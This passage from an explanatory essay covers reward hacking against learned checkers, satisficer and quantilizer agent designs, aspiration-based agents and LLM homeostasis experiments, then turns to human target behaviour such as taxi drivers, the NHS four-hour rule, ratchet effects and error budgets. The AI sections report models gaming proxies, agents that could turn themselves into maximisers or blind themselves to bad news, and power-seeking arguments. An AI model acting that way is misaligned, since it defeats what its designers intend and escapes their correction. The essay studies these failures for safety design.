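| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned checker, never updated | 0.617 | 0.063 |
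| Checker updated with another model's judgements | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Checker updated with real test results | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Real tests | 0.687 | 0.460 |

When the checker was never updated, the proxy score kept rising while real performance collapsed, and the model ended up writing very short, useless programs. Updating the checker every 25 steps, using real results for 10% of the recent outputs, prevented most of the damage.

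The table also provides some support for stopping. Even the model trained on real tests finished below its best result, so errors in the checker can't explain the whole decline in the other rows, though picking the best stretch of a noisy run also exaggerates the decline. A developer who had stopped the first model at its peak would have kept a result of 0.617, well above the 0.397 from updating the checker and training to the end. But finding that peak would have required real test results, which the developer could also have used to update the checker, so the two methods work together. These figures come from one training run for each source of reward.

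Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in theory. If the designers of the recommendation system can change the proxy regularly, they can add whatever the system has begun to neglect. Under certain conditions, this produces lasting gains, whereas any fixed proxy would eventually do harm.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a way to train an agent on a proxy without a better metric or a fixed stopping point. The method assumes that the proxy has a known correlation, r, with true reward over the normal behaviour of some existing system. It trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. In effect, the agent pursues the proxy but receives a penalty for unusual behaviour, with a relative weight of √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 when r is 0.9 and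 1.7 when r is 0.5. In tests on five environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one based on a similar penalty.

This approach selects four draws, the true optimum, when applied to the three outputs with the correct correlation of 0.88. But someone who estimates the correlation from 30 ordinary outputs has a 55% chance of seeing no bad ones. The estimate would then be 1 and the penalty zero, because the quality of good and middling outputs correlates perfectly with their scores.

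A metric may never stop needing repair. Wang and colleagues warn that when developers repeatedly update an evaluator and the model it scores, the two can come to share blind spots. Repairing a metric also requires real outcomes that arrive soon enough to use. Running a program's tests takes seconds, but a school may wait years to find out how well it prepared its pupils, and until then it may have to limit how hard it tries to raise their test scores.

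## Building an artificial agent that stops at enough

An obvious way to limit what an artificial agent does is to write the limit into its objective. Suppose a designer who wants ten paperclips, the stock example in discussions of AI risk, gives an agent one unit of utility for each paperclip up to ten and none for any beyond that.

Even so, the agent may not stop at ten. A standard agent maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If the agent is 99% sure that it has made ten paperclips, and otherwise it has made none, its expected utility is 9.9. Raising its certainty to 99.99% brings this to 9.999. The gain is tiny, but unless something in the objective counts against pursuing it, the agent should recount the paperclips, buy better sensors, make spares and guard them all.

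Penalising effort in the agent's objective helps. Suppose each recount halves the remaining chance of error and carries a penalty of 0.001 units. The sixth recount gains about 0.0016 and the seventh about 0.0008, so the agent stops after six. But this works only for effects that the designer thought to penalise. If the agent can become more certain by diverting a hospital's electricity, and the objective doesn't include a penalty for that harm, the cap on paperclips won't prevent it.

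### Armstrong's argument

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considered an agent that aims only for a set level of expected utility. In his example in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the agent gains one unit of utility per paperclip, with no cap, and its target is nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility has reached nine, so it has no need to count them again.

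This agent can make a mistake that the capped one avoids. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips will almost certainly produce nothing, but its expected yield is ten, so it meets the target. An agent with utility capped at nine would value the same gamble at practically zero.

Armstrong's main worry was that an agent able to rewrite itself could meet its target by becoming a maximiser. His argument runs as follows:

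1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
2. Having a maximiser at work therefore brings at least as much expected utility as having a satisficer with the same utility function and abilities.
3. If a satisficer has a plan that meets its target, turning itself into a maximiser and letting that agent carry out the plan will meet the target too.
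4. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, this is the easier route.

He concluded that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers find a very good way to ban this move. Banning self-modification wouldn't be enough, because the agent could build a separate maximiser.

A reader replied with a case in which a satisficer can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total at the start is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to nine, so she has to become one before the toss.

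This case depends on Sally judging each move separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would choose the one that ends with ten paperclips and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. She would still behave like a maximiser in this game. In other games, several strategies would meet the target, and she could choose among them in some other way.

Another objection is that an agent already above its target has no reason to change. Armstrong accepted this, but pointed out that an agent certain to stay above its target without acting would never do anything. He also rejected a rule that expected utility must never fall below the target in future, because an agent could satisfy it by blinding itself once it reached the target, so that it would receive no more bad news.

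Other readers thought a satisficer might avoid seizing power because people would resist that but might readily grant a modest request. That is plausible for a weak agent, but the prospect of resistance would do little to deter one that expects to win.

Outside cases like Sally's, the argument shows only that a satisficer's decision rule permits it to become a maximiser, not that it would want to. That is still a serious fault in a safety measure, because "good enough" doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent chooses. The designer has to supply a rule for that as well.

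### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule, called a "quantilizer". It starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

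The random choice limits the harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops every action below the cut-off and scales up the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

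Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as the person whose behaviour the trusted distribution describes. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or what the harm consists of.

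The earlier example of a program whose top-scoring output is a bad one, produced 2% of the time, shows how this works. Quantilizing its outputs by score gives:

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of the bad output | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Keeping the top half gives an average quality of 0.88, better than the 0.84 from the best of four draws. Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, because it can't return any output more than n times as often as the program produces it. With ten draws, the chance of a bad pick is about 18%, close to the 20% at q = 0.1.

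Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected utility for a given limit on harm. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it originally was, the best strategy is to raise the top-ranked actions to that limit and drop the rest. *When to use quantilization* contrasts this with an agent that picks the action with the best combined score for reward and familiarity. That agent has no comparable guarantee, because all the hidden harm might lie in the one action it picks.

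Quantilizers also offer an answer to Armstrong's objection. If the trusted person would build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will build one at most one time in 100,000, however well a maximiser would serve its objective.

### Where the guarantee fails

The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but asks where trusted distributions come from. Treating every outcome as equally likely wouldn't be safe. Suppose shutting down leads to one final outcome and staying switched on leads to nine others. Averaged over all the ways of ranking the ten outcomes, a quantilizer that treats them as equally likely stays on nine times out of ten. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) develops this kind of argument for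 a range of decision rules, including quantilizing.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound quickly. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a person would take each one 1% of the time. The person causes the disaster one time in a million. An agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.1 could take each action 10% of the time and cause the disaster one time in a thousand. Over ten steps, the probability of disaster could grow by a factor of ten billion. Applying the rule once to complete plans avoids this multiplication, but there may be far too many plans to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for sequences of decisions, but it only works when the environment has a finite number of states and the hidden harm takes the form of a penalty added to the reward.

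A quantilizer can also cause problems when ordinary behaviour has hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose 90% of a person's actions each do 1 unit of good that the objective doesn't measure, and the other 10% each do 9 units of harm. These cancel out on average, so the person seems harmless. But if the harmful tenth happens to score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only from that tenth and does 9 units of harm every time. The derivation above doesn't rule this out because it assumes that hidden effects are never positive.

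*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to hidden benefits with a known upper limit. If the benefits have no limit but the harms do, either plain imitation or full maximising offers a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using recordings of people playing as the trusted distribution. In each game the agent received a flawed objective:

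| Game | Recordings | Flawed objective | How the maximiser exploited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 901 | Be as far to the right as possible | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Lean forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Get a high score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers indefinitely |

The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games, but a quantilizer did much better than imitating the players only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. In the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in Video Pinball, the only game where Taylor's guarantee should have applied. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, but Carey trained neural networks to approximate one. The top tenth of 380 pinball games is also only 38 games, which may have been too few to learn from.

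These are small tests, and applying the method to a powerful general agent is much harder. In a discussion on the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts.

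A narrower version already exists for language models, which write by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) removes any choice whose estimated safety falls below a threshold and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. This resembles quantilizing, but uses a fixed threshold instead of a fixed fraction. If 80% of the model's usual probability passes the filter, each remaining choice becomes 1.25 times as likely. Repetition is again a problem for harms that the safety estimate misses, since 20 such steps could make a particular harmful answer about 87 times as likely.

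### Aiming for a range

Maximising always meets a satisficer's target, because the target has no upper limit. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considered an agent that must keep its expected utility within a range.

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent's target is an average between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent picks one of the other two. An agent that always takes the larger value averages (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 8.3, which is too high. No consistent ranking of the three actions gives an average within the range. But an agent that takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0 averages exactly 5. Its preferences are circular, so it can't be maximising any utility function over these actions.

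Armstrong saw that this doesn't make the agent safe. It could toss a coin, carry out the most extreme plan available if it lands heads, and waste its time if it lands tails. The expected utility would be in the middle of the range, but half the time the agent would do what the designer feared. The agent may also have a reason to avoid information, because if its current uncertainty puts the expected utility inside the range, learning the truth could push it out.

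Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give a procedure for meeting targets of this kind over a series of decisions. The agent has a model of its environment and can calculate the lowest and highest expected total it could reach after each action. With one metric, it works roughly like this:

1. The agent starts with an aspiration, a range of acceptable expected totals.
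2. It picks a candidate action by any method the designer likes.
3. If the candidate would lead to totals that are too high or too low, the agent mixes it with an action that errs in the other direction.
4. After seeing the result of its action, the agent sets a new aspiration for the remaining steps and repeats the process.

For example, suppose the aspiration is an expected total of exactly 5. The candidate action leads to at least 6, and another action leads to at most 3. The agent takes the first action with probability two-thirds and then aims for 6, or takes the second with probability one-third and then aims for 3. The expected total is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 3 = 5.

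Step 4 keeps the average total on target when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an action allows expected totals from 2 to 10 and the agent's aspiration is 5, which is three-eighths of the way up that range. Good luck would change the range to 4 to 12 and bad luck to 0 to 8, with equal chances. The agent stays three-eighths of the way up in either case, so it aims for 7 after good luck and 3 after bad luck. These targets average 5, but the agent doesn't try to hit 5 every time. A user who needs exactly ten paperclips may be unhappy with an agent that makes none half the time and 20 the other half, so Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total less variable.

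The same procedure handles several metrics without combining them into one score. A user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The metrics can also be probabilities, so a user could require at least a 95% chance of finishing a task and at most a 1% chance of an accident.

*Non-maximizing policies* leaves open how the agent should pick its candidate actions, and much of the agent's safety depends on that choice. The target alone does not prevent the agent from picking an extreme action and offsetting it with a wasteful one. Dima and colleagues propose favouring actions close to a default behaviour, or ones that keep the agent out of positions from which it could cause a lot of disorder. They advise against maximising these safety criteria too, and suggest choosing at random, with a bias towards safer actions. The wider project behind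 the algorithm, described in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, aims to do without a utility function.

Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm meets any achievable aspiration, but only in a finite environment that the agent can model fully and in which it never returns to an earlier state. Their numerical experiments tested only the search for the reference plans used to work out what is achievable, in small, randomly generated environments with two actions at each step. A version that learns about its environment by trial and error has only preliminary results, for a single metric.

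### Holding several quantities steady

Living bodies keep their temperature, water and blood sugar near set points, and too much of any of them can be as harmful as too little. A designer can copy this by penalising an agent for going above a set point as well as below it. Making extra paperclips would then reduce the agent's reward, whereas with a capped reward the extra paperclips would have no effect on it.

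Having several set points also discourages the agent from perfecting one quantity while neglecting the rest. Suppose the penalty for each quantity is the square of its distance from its set point. Being 2 units off on two quantities gives a total penalty of 8, while being 4 off on one and 0 off on the other gives 16. So the agent gains most by correcting whichever quantity is furthest from its set point. But it still gains by becoming surer that every quantity will stay near its set point, so the problem of endless checking remains.

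Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can hold quantities steady when the rewards favour it. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times per model, with 100 steps in each run. At every step the model received the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

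In the simplest task, each model chose how much to eat to keep an internal level near a target. The level also changed by a random amount between −5 and +3 at each step. The model earned 1 point per unit eaten, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

With two independent levels to manage, both models sometimes drove one of them far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within 5 units of their targets, each set at 100, for the first few steps, and then began to overfeed the second:

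| Step | Amount added to second level | Distance above target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 33 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 45 | 80 | 955 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

By step 99 the model was earning 325 points for eating and losing about 110,000 for being too far above the target. No sensible way of adding up the rewards justifies this. In another run, the same model managed both levels well for about 40 steps before one of them drifted upwards and ended 227 above its target.

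A third task had no set points. The model divided up to ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, starting from totals of 110 and 120. It should have ended with about 615 of each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it gave everything to the first goal and finished with 1,076 and 154. Under the task's logarithmic rewards, this earned about 254 points before any penalty for imbalance, compared with 337 for an even split. Explicitly telling the models to balance the two goals improved the results but didn't prevent such failures.

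In other failures, the model took too little. In a fourth task, it harvested a crop that grew back, up to a limit of 20 units. In one run, GPT-4o mini cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units, even when the crop grew back to its limit after every harvest. Under the task's growth formula, it could have taken 5 every time without depleting the crop.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the failures as resembling those of a runaway optimiser, but they also consider whether the models were copying their own recent answers. The overfeeding run fits that explanation well, since the amounts mostly rose by five at a time (15, 20, 25, 30), as if the model were continuing a number sequence. The instructions may also have encouraged excess, because they included "optimise for the best rewards" and the task rewarded eating. Testing a version with no reward for eating would help to separate these explanations.

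The results show that such failures happen, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often. The two models they tested are also far weaker than today's. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that widely used commercial and open models still become less reliable over long tasks, and that the risk of failure increases as a task goes on. But it doesn't test whether they can hold a quantity steady, so it can't show whether newer models would overfeed too.

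A very simple program would have done well in these two set-point tasks by adding whatever was missing when a level was below its target and nothing when it was above. The random changes push each level down slightly on average, so any excess tends to disappear on its own. Where a designer can measure a quantity directly and knows the right level, it may be safer to use a rule like this to maintain that level and keep the language model for other work.

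## What people and organisations do when a target is met

A simple program can hold a level steady partly because it has nothing to gain from beating or missing it, but people who work to a threshold often have something to gain. They know where the threshold is, may lose money or a job by missing it, and can guess what their managers will do if they beat it easily.

### Taxi drivers and the daily target

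New York taxi drivers are useful to study because they choose when to stop. A driver who doesn't own a cab typically leases one for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, keeps the fares and can go home at any point. Camerer and colleagues based their claim about daily income targets on how working hours varied with hourly earnings. If a driver always stops at a sum T and earns W an hour, the shift lasts T/W hours, so a 1% rise in hourly earnings shortens it by about 1%, which economists call an elasticity of −1. In their two larger samples, of 1,044 and 712 shifts, the estimated elasticity ranged from about −0.9 to −1.3 once they had allowed for errors in the records.

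Stopping at a fixed sum wastes the best hours. Suppose fares bring in $20 an hour on a slow day and $40 on a busy one, and a driver wants $480 from one day of each kind:

| Rule | Hours on the slow day | Hours on the busy day | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at $240 each day | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Work the same hours each day | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Work longer on the busy day | 6 | 9 | 15 |

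A driver who stops at a daily earnings target works longest on the days that pay least per hour. This wastes less time when hourly earnings vary less from day to day. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, found that New York taxi drivers' average hourly earnings were within 10% of the level predicted from the calendar on more than 95% of days. If hourly earnings are 10% above average one day and 10% below the next, a driver with a daily target works only about 1% longer than one with fixed hours to earn the same amount.

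Farber had electronic records of every trip from 2009 to 2013 and analysed more than five million shifts by 8,802 drivers. His results largely contradict the earlier ones. Drivers worked roughly 6% longer when hourly earnings were 10% higher, an elasticity of about +0.59.

The results depend heavily on how researchers handle recording errors. Hourly earnings are income divided by hours, so a record that overstates the length of a shift also understates its hourly earnings, and the driver appears to work longer when pay is low. Farber avoided this by using what other drivers earned on the same day. Without that correction, the same data gave elasticities close to zero or slightly negative. Camerer and colleagues had made a similar correction, but with data from far fewer other drivers.

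A minority of drivers might still have been working to a target, so Farber also estimated elasticities for individuals. About 25% of day-shift drivers and 11% of night-shift drivers had negative elasticities, but only around one in a thousand were below −0.5. New drivers became more responsive with practice, their elasticities rising from about 0.3 in their second week to 0.7 in their third year, and those who responded least at the start were more likely to quit.

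Taxi drivers don't earn more per hour in the rain, because slow traffic cancels out the extra custom. They therefore can't be reaching their targets sooner and going home, which was the target theory's explanation for why taxis are hard to find in the rain. There are about 7% fewer cabs on the street in wet hours, and Farber thinks some drivers stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

Income may still have some influence on when drivers stop. In 2011 Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed an earlier, much smaller dataset of Farber's and found signs that drivers had targets for both income and hours. In 2021 Neil Thakral and Linh Tô reported that money earned late in a shift makes drivers more likely to stop, while money earned early has little effect. If drivers had a fixed daily income target, it would not matter when in the shift they earned the money.

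### Crowding at the line

A target can change how hard people try near it even if they don't always stop there. In the standard model, which Farber sets out, people mind falling short of a target more than they enjoy exceeding it by the same amount. Suppose a dollar is worth 1.2 units of utility to a driver below the target and 0.8 above it. An hour that brings in $30 is then worth 36 units before the target and 24 after it. If the tiredness from another hour lowers the driver's utility by between 24 and 36 units, the driver will work up to the target and stop there. Many people who find the work somewhat more or less tiring will therefore stop at the same point, which economists call bunching.

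Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined about 9.5 million marathon finishing times and found significant bunching at round numbers such as four hours. Runners plan for these times and adjust their effort near the end. Rewards such as qualifying for another race can't explain the bunching. A time of 3:59 is barely a better physical performance than 4:01, but runners who miss their goal report a sharp drop in satisfaction.

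Some runners who finish in 3:59 would have taken 4:02 without the round number to aim for, so this bunching doesn't mean that runners slow down once they are sure of meeting the target. Runners just short of the threshold try harder because of it, but it has little effect on a runner on course for 4:25, who can't reach it.

### The four-hour limit in emergency departments

In 2004 the English National Health Service (NHS) began requiring hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the target to 95% in 2010. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye report in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019) that a hospital that missed the 95% target in any week of 2011–12 paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Many departments installed screens that changed colour as a patient's deadline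 approached, and managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

Emergency department waiting times bunched even more strikingly than marathon times. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit.

Measuring the effect on patients was difficult, because the limit applied to every public hospital at once and nobody had collected waiting times systematically beforehand. Gruber and colleagues therefore used the bunching in waiting times. They fitted a smooth curve to the times of patients who left before three hours or after six hours and forty minutes, and used it to estimate how long everyone in between would have waited without the limit. They then used the same method to estimate what admissions, costs and deaths would have been.

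| Outcome for affected patients | Estimated effect of the limit |
| --- | --- |
| Time in the department | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
| Tests in the department | About 5% more |
| Admissions to a ward | 12% more |
| Cost over 30 days | About 5% higher |
| Deaths within 30 days | 14% fewer |
| Deaths within a year | 3% fewer |

The extra admissions brought no significant increase in treatment or in time spent in hospital, so doctors seem to have admitted many of these patients mainly to meet the time limit. But the limit also appears to have saved lives, about 15,000 in 2012–13 by the Institute for Fiscal Studies' estimate. Gruber and colleagues put the cost at about $43,000 per year of life saved, slightly above the range Britain used to judge treatments.

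Two comparisons suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved those lives. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waiting times fell most, although admissions rose no more for these than for others. On days when the wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about as much as on other days. The benefits were largest for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where delay is dangerous, and there was no benefit for several cancers.

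The method assumes that doctors hurried patients more or less at random from among those who would otherwise have waited more than four hours. Gruber and colleagues found that the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small. The method would also miss harm to patients who left within three hours, for instance if doctors neglected new arrivals to deal with those close to the limit. The researchers looked for such harm and found no sign of it.

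Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. Open Forum, an Australian policy site, reports that a similar four-hour rule reduced overcrowding in a study of 16 hospitals, but that its effect on deaths within 30 days remained unclear.

### When the target is far out of reach

English hospitals last met the 95% standard for four-hour A&E waits in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that 70.8% of patients were admitted, transferred or discharged within four hours in 2022–23, and 74.9% in 2025–26. NHS England has set lower interim targets since 2023, most recently 85% by 2028–29.

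A hospital in this position has more late patients than it can help. Suppose a doctor has a spare hour, which could either get three patients out after 3 hours 50 minutes instead of 4 hours 10, or cut one patient's wait from 14 hours to 11. The first option saves an hour of waiting in total and brings three patients within the target. The second saves three hours but leaves the hospital's score unchanged, because that patient is late either way.

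Something similar happened when the NHS was pursuing an interim A&E target of 78%. Patient Safety Learning reports that NHS England planned to concentrate on "near miss" breaches, children, and patients who didn't need a bed. Critics objected that this ignored very long waits, which do more harm. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* reports that the share of patients who wait 12 hours or more has tripled since before the pandemic. These patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving as those who wait two hours, though this may be partly because sicker patients wait longer.

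The national figure also mixes major departments with walk-in centres that treat minor injuries. NHS Providers (2026) reports that 74.1% of all patients were within the limit in February 2026, but only 60.3% of those in major departments.

One response is to add a second threshold beyond the first. In March 2026, hospitals could earn a share of £80 million if their major A&E departments dealt with 90% of patients within four hours and met a standard for 12-hour waits. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) welcomed the slight fall in waiting times but said that the scheme had missed the mark. The second threshold gives hospitals a reason to help a patient who has waited 11 hours, but not one who has already waited 13.

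### The ratchet effect

Doing well can also leave a worker worse off if managers respond by asking for more. People may raise their own aspirations after a success, but here somebody else raises the target, and the worker can anticipate it.

Suppose a firm pays a bonus of £6 for each unit above the target and deducts £6 for each unit below it. Each year it moves the target part of the way towards the last year's output:

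new target = old target + λ × (output − old target),

where λ (lambda) is the share of the gap that it closes. Let λ be a half, and suppose a worker who normally makes 100 units makes 110 in one year, then returns to 100.

| Year | Output | Target | Bonus or deduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | +£60 |
| 2 | 100 | 105 | −£30 |
| 3 | 100 | 102.5 | −£15 |
| 4 | 100 | 101.25 | −£7.50 |
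| All later years | 100 | Falling towards 100 | −£7.50 in total |

The deductions add up to exactly £60, so the worker's only gain is having the money early. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the general case in 1980. With an interest rate of r a year and a bonus of b per unit, an extra unit is really worth

b × r/(r + λ).

At 10% interest, the £6 bonus for an extra unit is worth only £1 if making that unit raises later targets. A worker for whom the unit costs £3 of effort would make it if the target were fixed, but not if the target moves. This is the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good results now make later targets harder.

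In the 1950s the economist Joseph Berliner described how Soviet factory managers took care not to beat the plan by much, because planners based the next plan on what the factory had just produced. The sociologist Donald Roy saw something similar in the 1940s while working in a Chicago machine shop that paid operators by the piece. On easy jobs the operators could have earned more than $1.25 an hour, but they stopped at about that level and idled, because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned more. They wanted more money but didn't believe they would be allowed to keep earning it, although to an observer they would have looked like the taxi drivers in Camerer's account, content with a fixed daily sum.

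Managers have good reason to adjust targets because past output is often their best evidence of what is possible. They can weaken the ratchet effect by promising to leave a target alone for several years, or by basing each worker's target on what others produce. In experiments published in 2011, Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval found that competition also nearly eliminated the effect, whether workers could move to another employer or employers could choose between workers.

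### Reliability targets and error budgets

Engineers who run online services use a threshold meant to free effort for other work. Google described the method in the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. The company sets an availability target for each service, such as working 99.9% of the time. Over thirty days, or 43,200 minutes, this target permits about 43 minutes of failure, which the engineers call the error budget.

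| Availability target | Permitted failure in 30 days |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes 19 seconds |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

Engineers have several reasons not to aim for 100% availability. Users reach a service through phones, home routers and networks that also fail. If a user's own connection works 99% of the time and fails independently of the service, the user can reach a 99.9% service 98.9% of the time. A perfect service would raise this only to 99%, which few people would notice. In the book's example, going from 99.9% to 99.99% would be worth about $900 to a service with revenue of $1 million. If the improvement costs more than that, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

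The other main reason is that changes cause failures. Google's engineers attributed roughly 70% of outages to changes in a running system, so the surest way to approach 100% reliability would be to stop improving the service. Before error budgets, developers wanted to release new features quickly, while the people who kept the service running wanted to slow releases down. An error budget gives both sides one number to work with. Developers can release changes until the budget is used up, and then they pause most releases and work on reliability.

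Suppose a service has a 99.9% availability target, which gives it a budget of about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Unavoidable faults take up 13 minutes, and each release has a one in ten chance of causing a 30-minute outage. A release then uses three minutes of the budget on average, so the remaining 30 minutes allow ten releases. If better monitoring halves the length of an outage, the same budget allows 20, which gives developers a reason to improve monitoring without being told to. At 99.99%, the unavoidable faults alone would exceed the budget, leaving no room for releases. Even at 99.9%, a team that makes ten releases has about a one in four chance of two or more outages, which would exceed the budget.

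Chubby, an internal system that other Google services relied on, failed so rarely that teams began to build software that couldn't cope without it. When Chubby exceeded its reliability target over a quarter, its engineers deliberately switched it off for a short time so that those teams would find and fix the weakness.

An error budget can still hide harm, because an average failure rate of one request in a thousand could mean that each customer sees an occasional error or that one customer in a thousand has no service at all. The method also suits only products whose failures people can tolerate. The book names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to its advice against aiming for 100% reliability.

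### Which thresholds people game

The four-hour limit still seems to have saved lives even though hospitals gamed it, so gaming alone doesn't prove that a threshold has failed. It matters more whether the easiest way to meet the target also serves the goal. When most hospitals were close to the 95% target, they could reach it by treating people sooner, which helped patients, or by moving them to a ward, which mostly cost money. Now that a quarter of patients wait longer than four hours, it is easier to concentrate on those who need the least care. The Institute for Fiscal Studies judged that the limit worked well for patients when hospitals were broadly meeting it, which they no longer are.

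How people respond to a target also depends on how much control they have over the measurement. A marathon runner can't move the finish line or stop the official clock, so the only honest way to finish under four hours is to run faster. Hospitals have more control over when a recorded wait ends. HSJ, a health-service magazine, reported a Conservative Party claim, based on figures from 111 NHS trusts, that hospitals moved patients to assessment units to avoid breaching the limit and left them there for an average of 17 hours. This was the party's reading of the figures, but the practice it describes is an example of Goodhart's law, since the recorded wait would end while the patient kept waiting. An engineering team that decides what counts as an outage could also meet its target without making its service more reliable.

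People also need to be able to use whatever they gain by meeting the target. Roy's machinists and Google's engineers both stopped short of the most they could have achieved. The machinists hid their spare capacity and wasted it, while the engineers could openly use theirs for releases because their target didn't rise when they met it. If a manager responded to a quarter with few outages by raising the target from 99.9% to 99.99%, the engineers would have the same reason to hold back as the machinists had.

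## Defining enough by needs, perceptions or principles

A hospital target is usually a compromise between what would be good for patients and what staff can manage, and the people who set it can change it if it works badly. It is harder to say what income or level of consumption is enough for a person. Social researchers have tried to answer this by listing what people need and adding up the cost, survey researchers by asking people what they consider enough, and philosophers by working out what people owe one another.

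### Pricing a list of needs

Tamberg, Fisch-Romito and Steinberger (2026), in *Determinants of Well-Being*, describe theories in which human needs are few, finite and the same for everyone, although people can meet them in endless ways. If those theories are right, a person can have enough food to meet their needs, even though they may never have enough of what they would like to eat. But a need such as taking part in society has no price, so researchers have to choose goods and services that would meet it.

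In the United Kingdom, members of the public make that choice. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) gives the latest budgets, which rest on more than 160 discussion groups held since 2008. Each group consists of people from one kind of household, such as pensioners or parents, with a mixture of incomes and backgrounds. They imagine walking through the home of a hypothetical person like themselves and agree on what that person would need, how good each item should be, which shop it should come from and how long it should last. A nutritionist checks the menus and an energy specialist works out how much fuel is needed. Later groups review the list, and the researchers price it. They divide each item's price by the number of weeks it lasts, so a £300 washing machine that lasts eight years would add 72p a week.

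| Weekly budget, 2026 | Single adult | Couple with two young children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food and alcohol | £88 | £225 |
| Rent | £137 | £184 |
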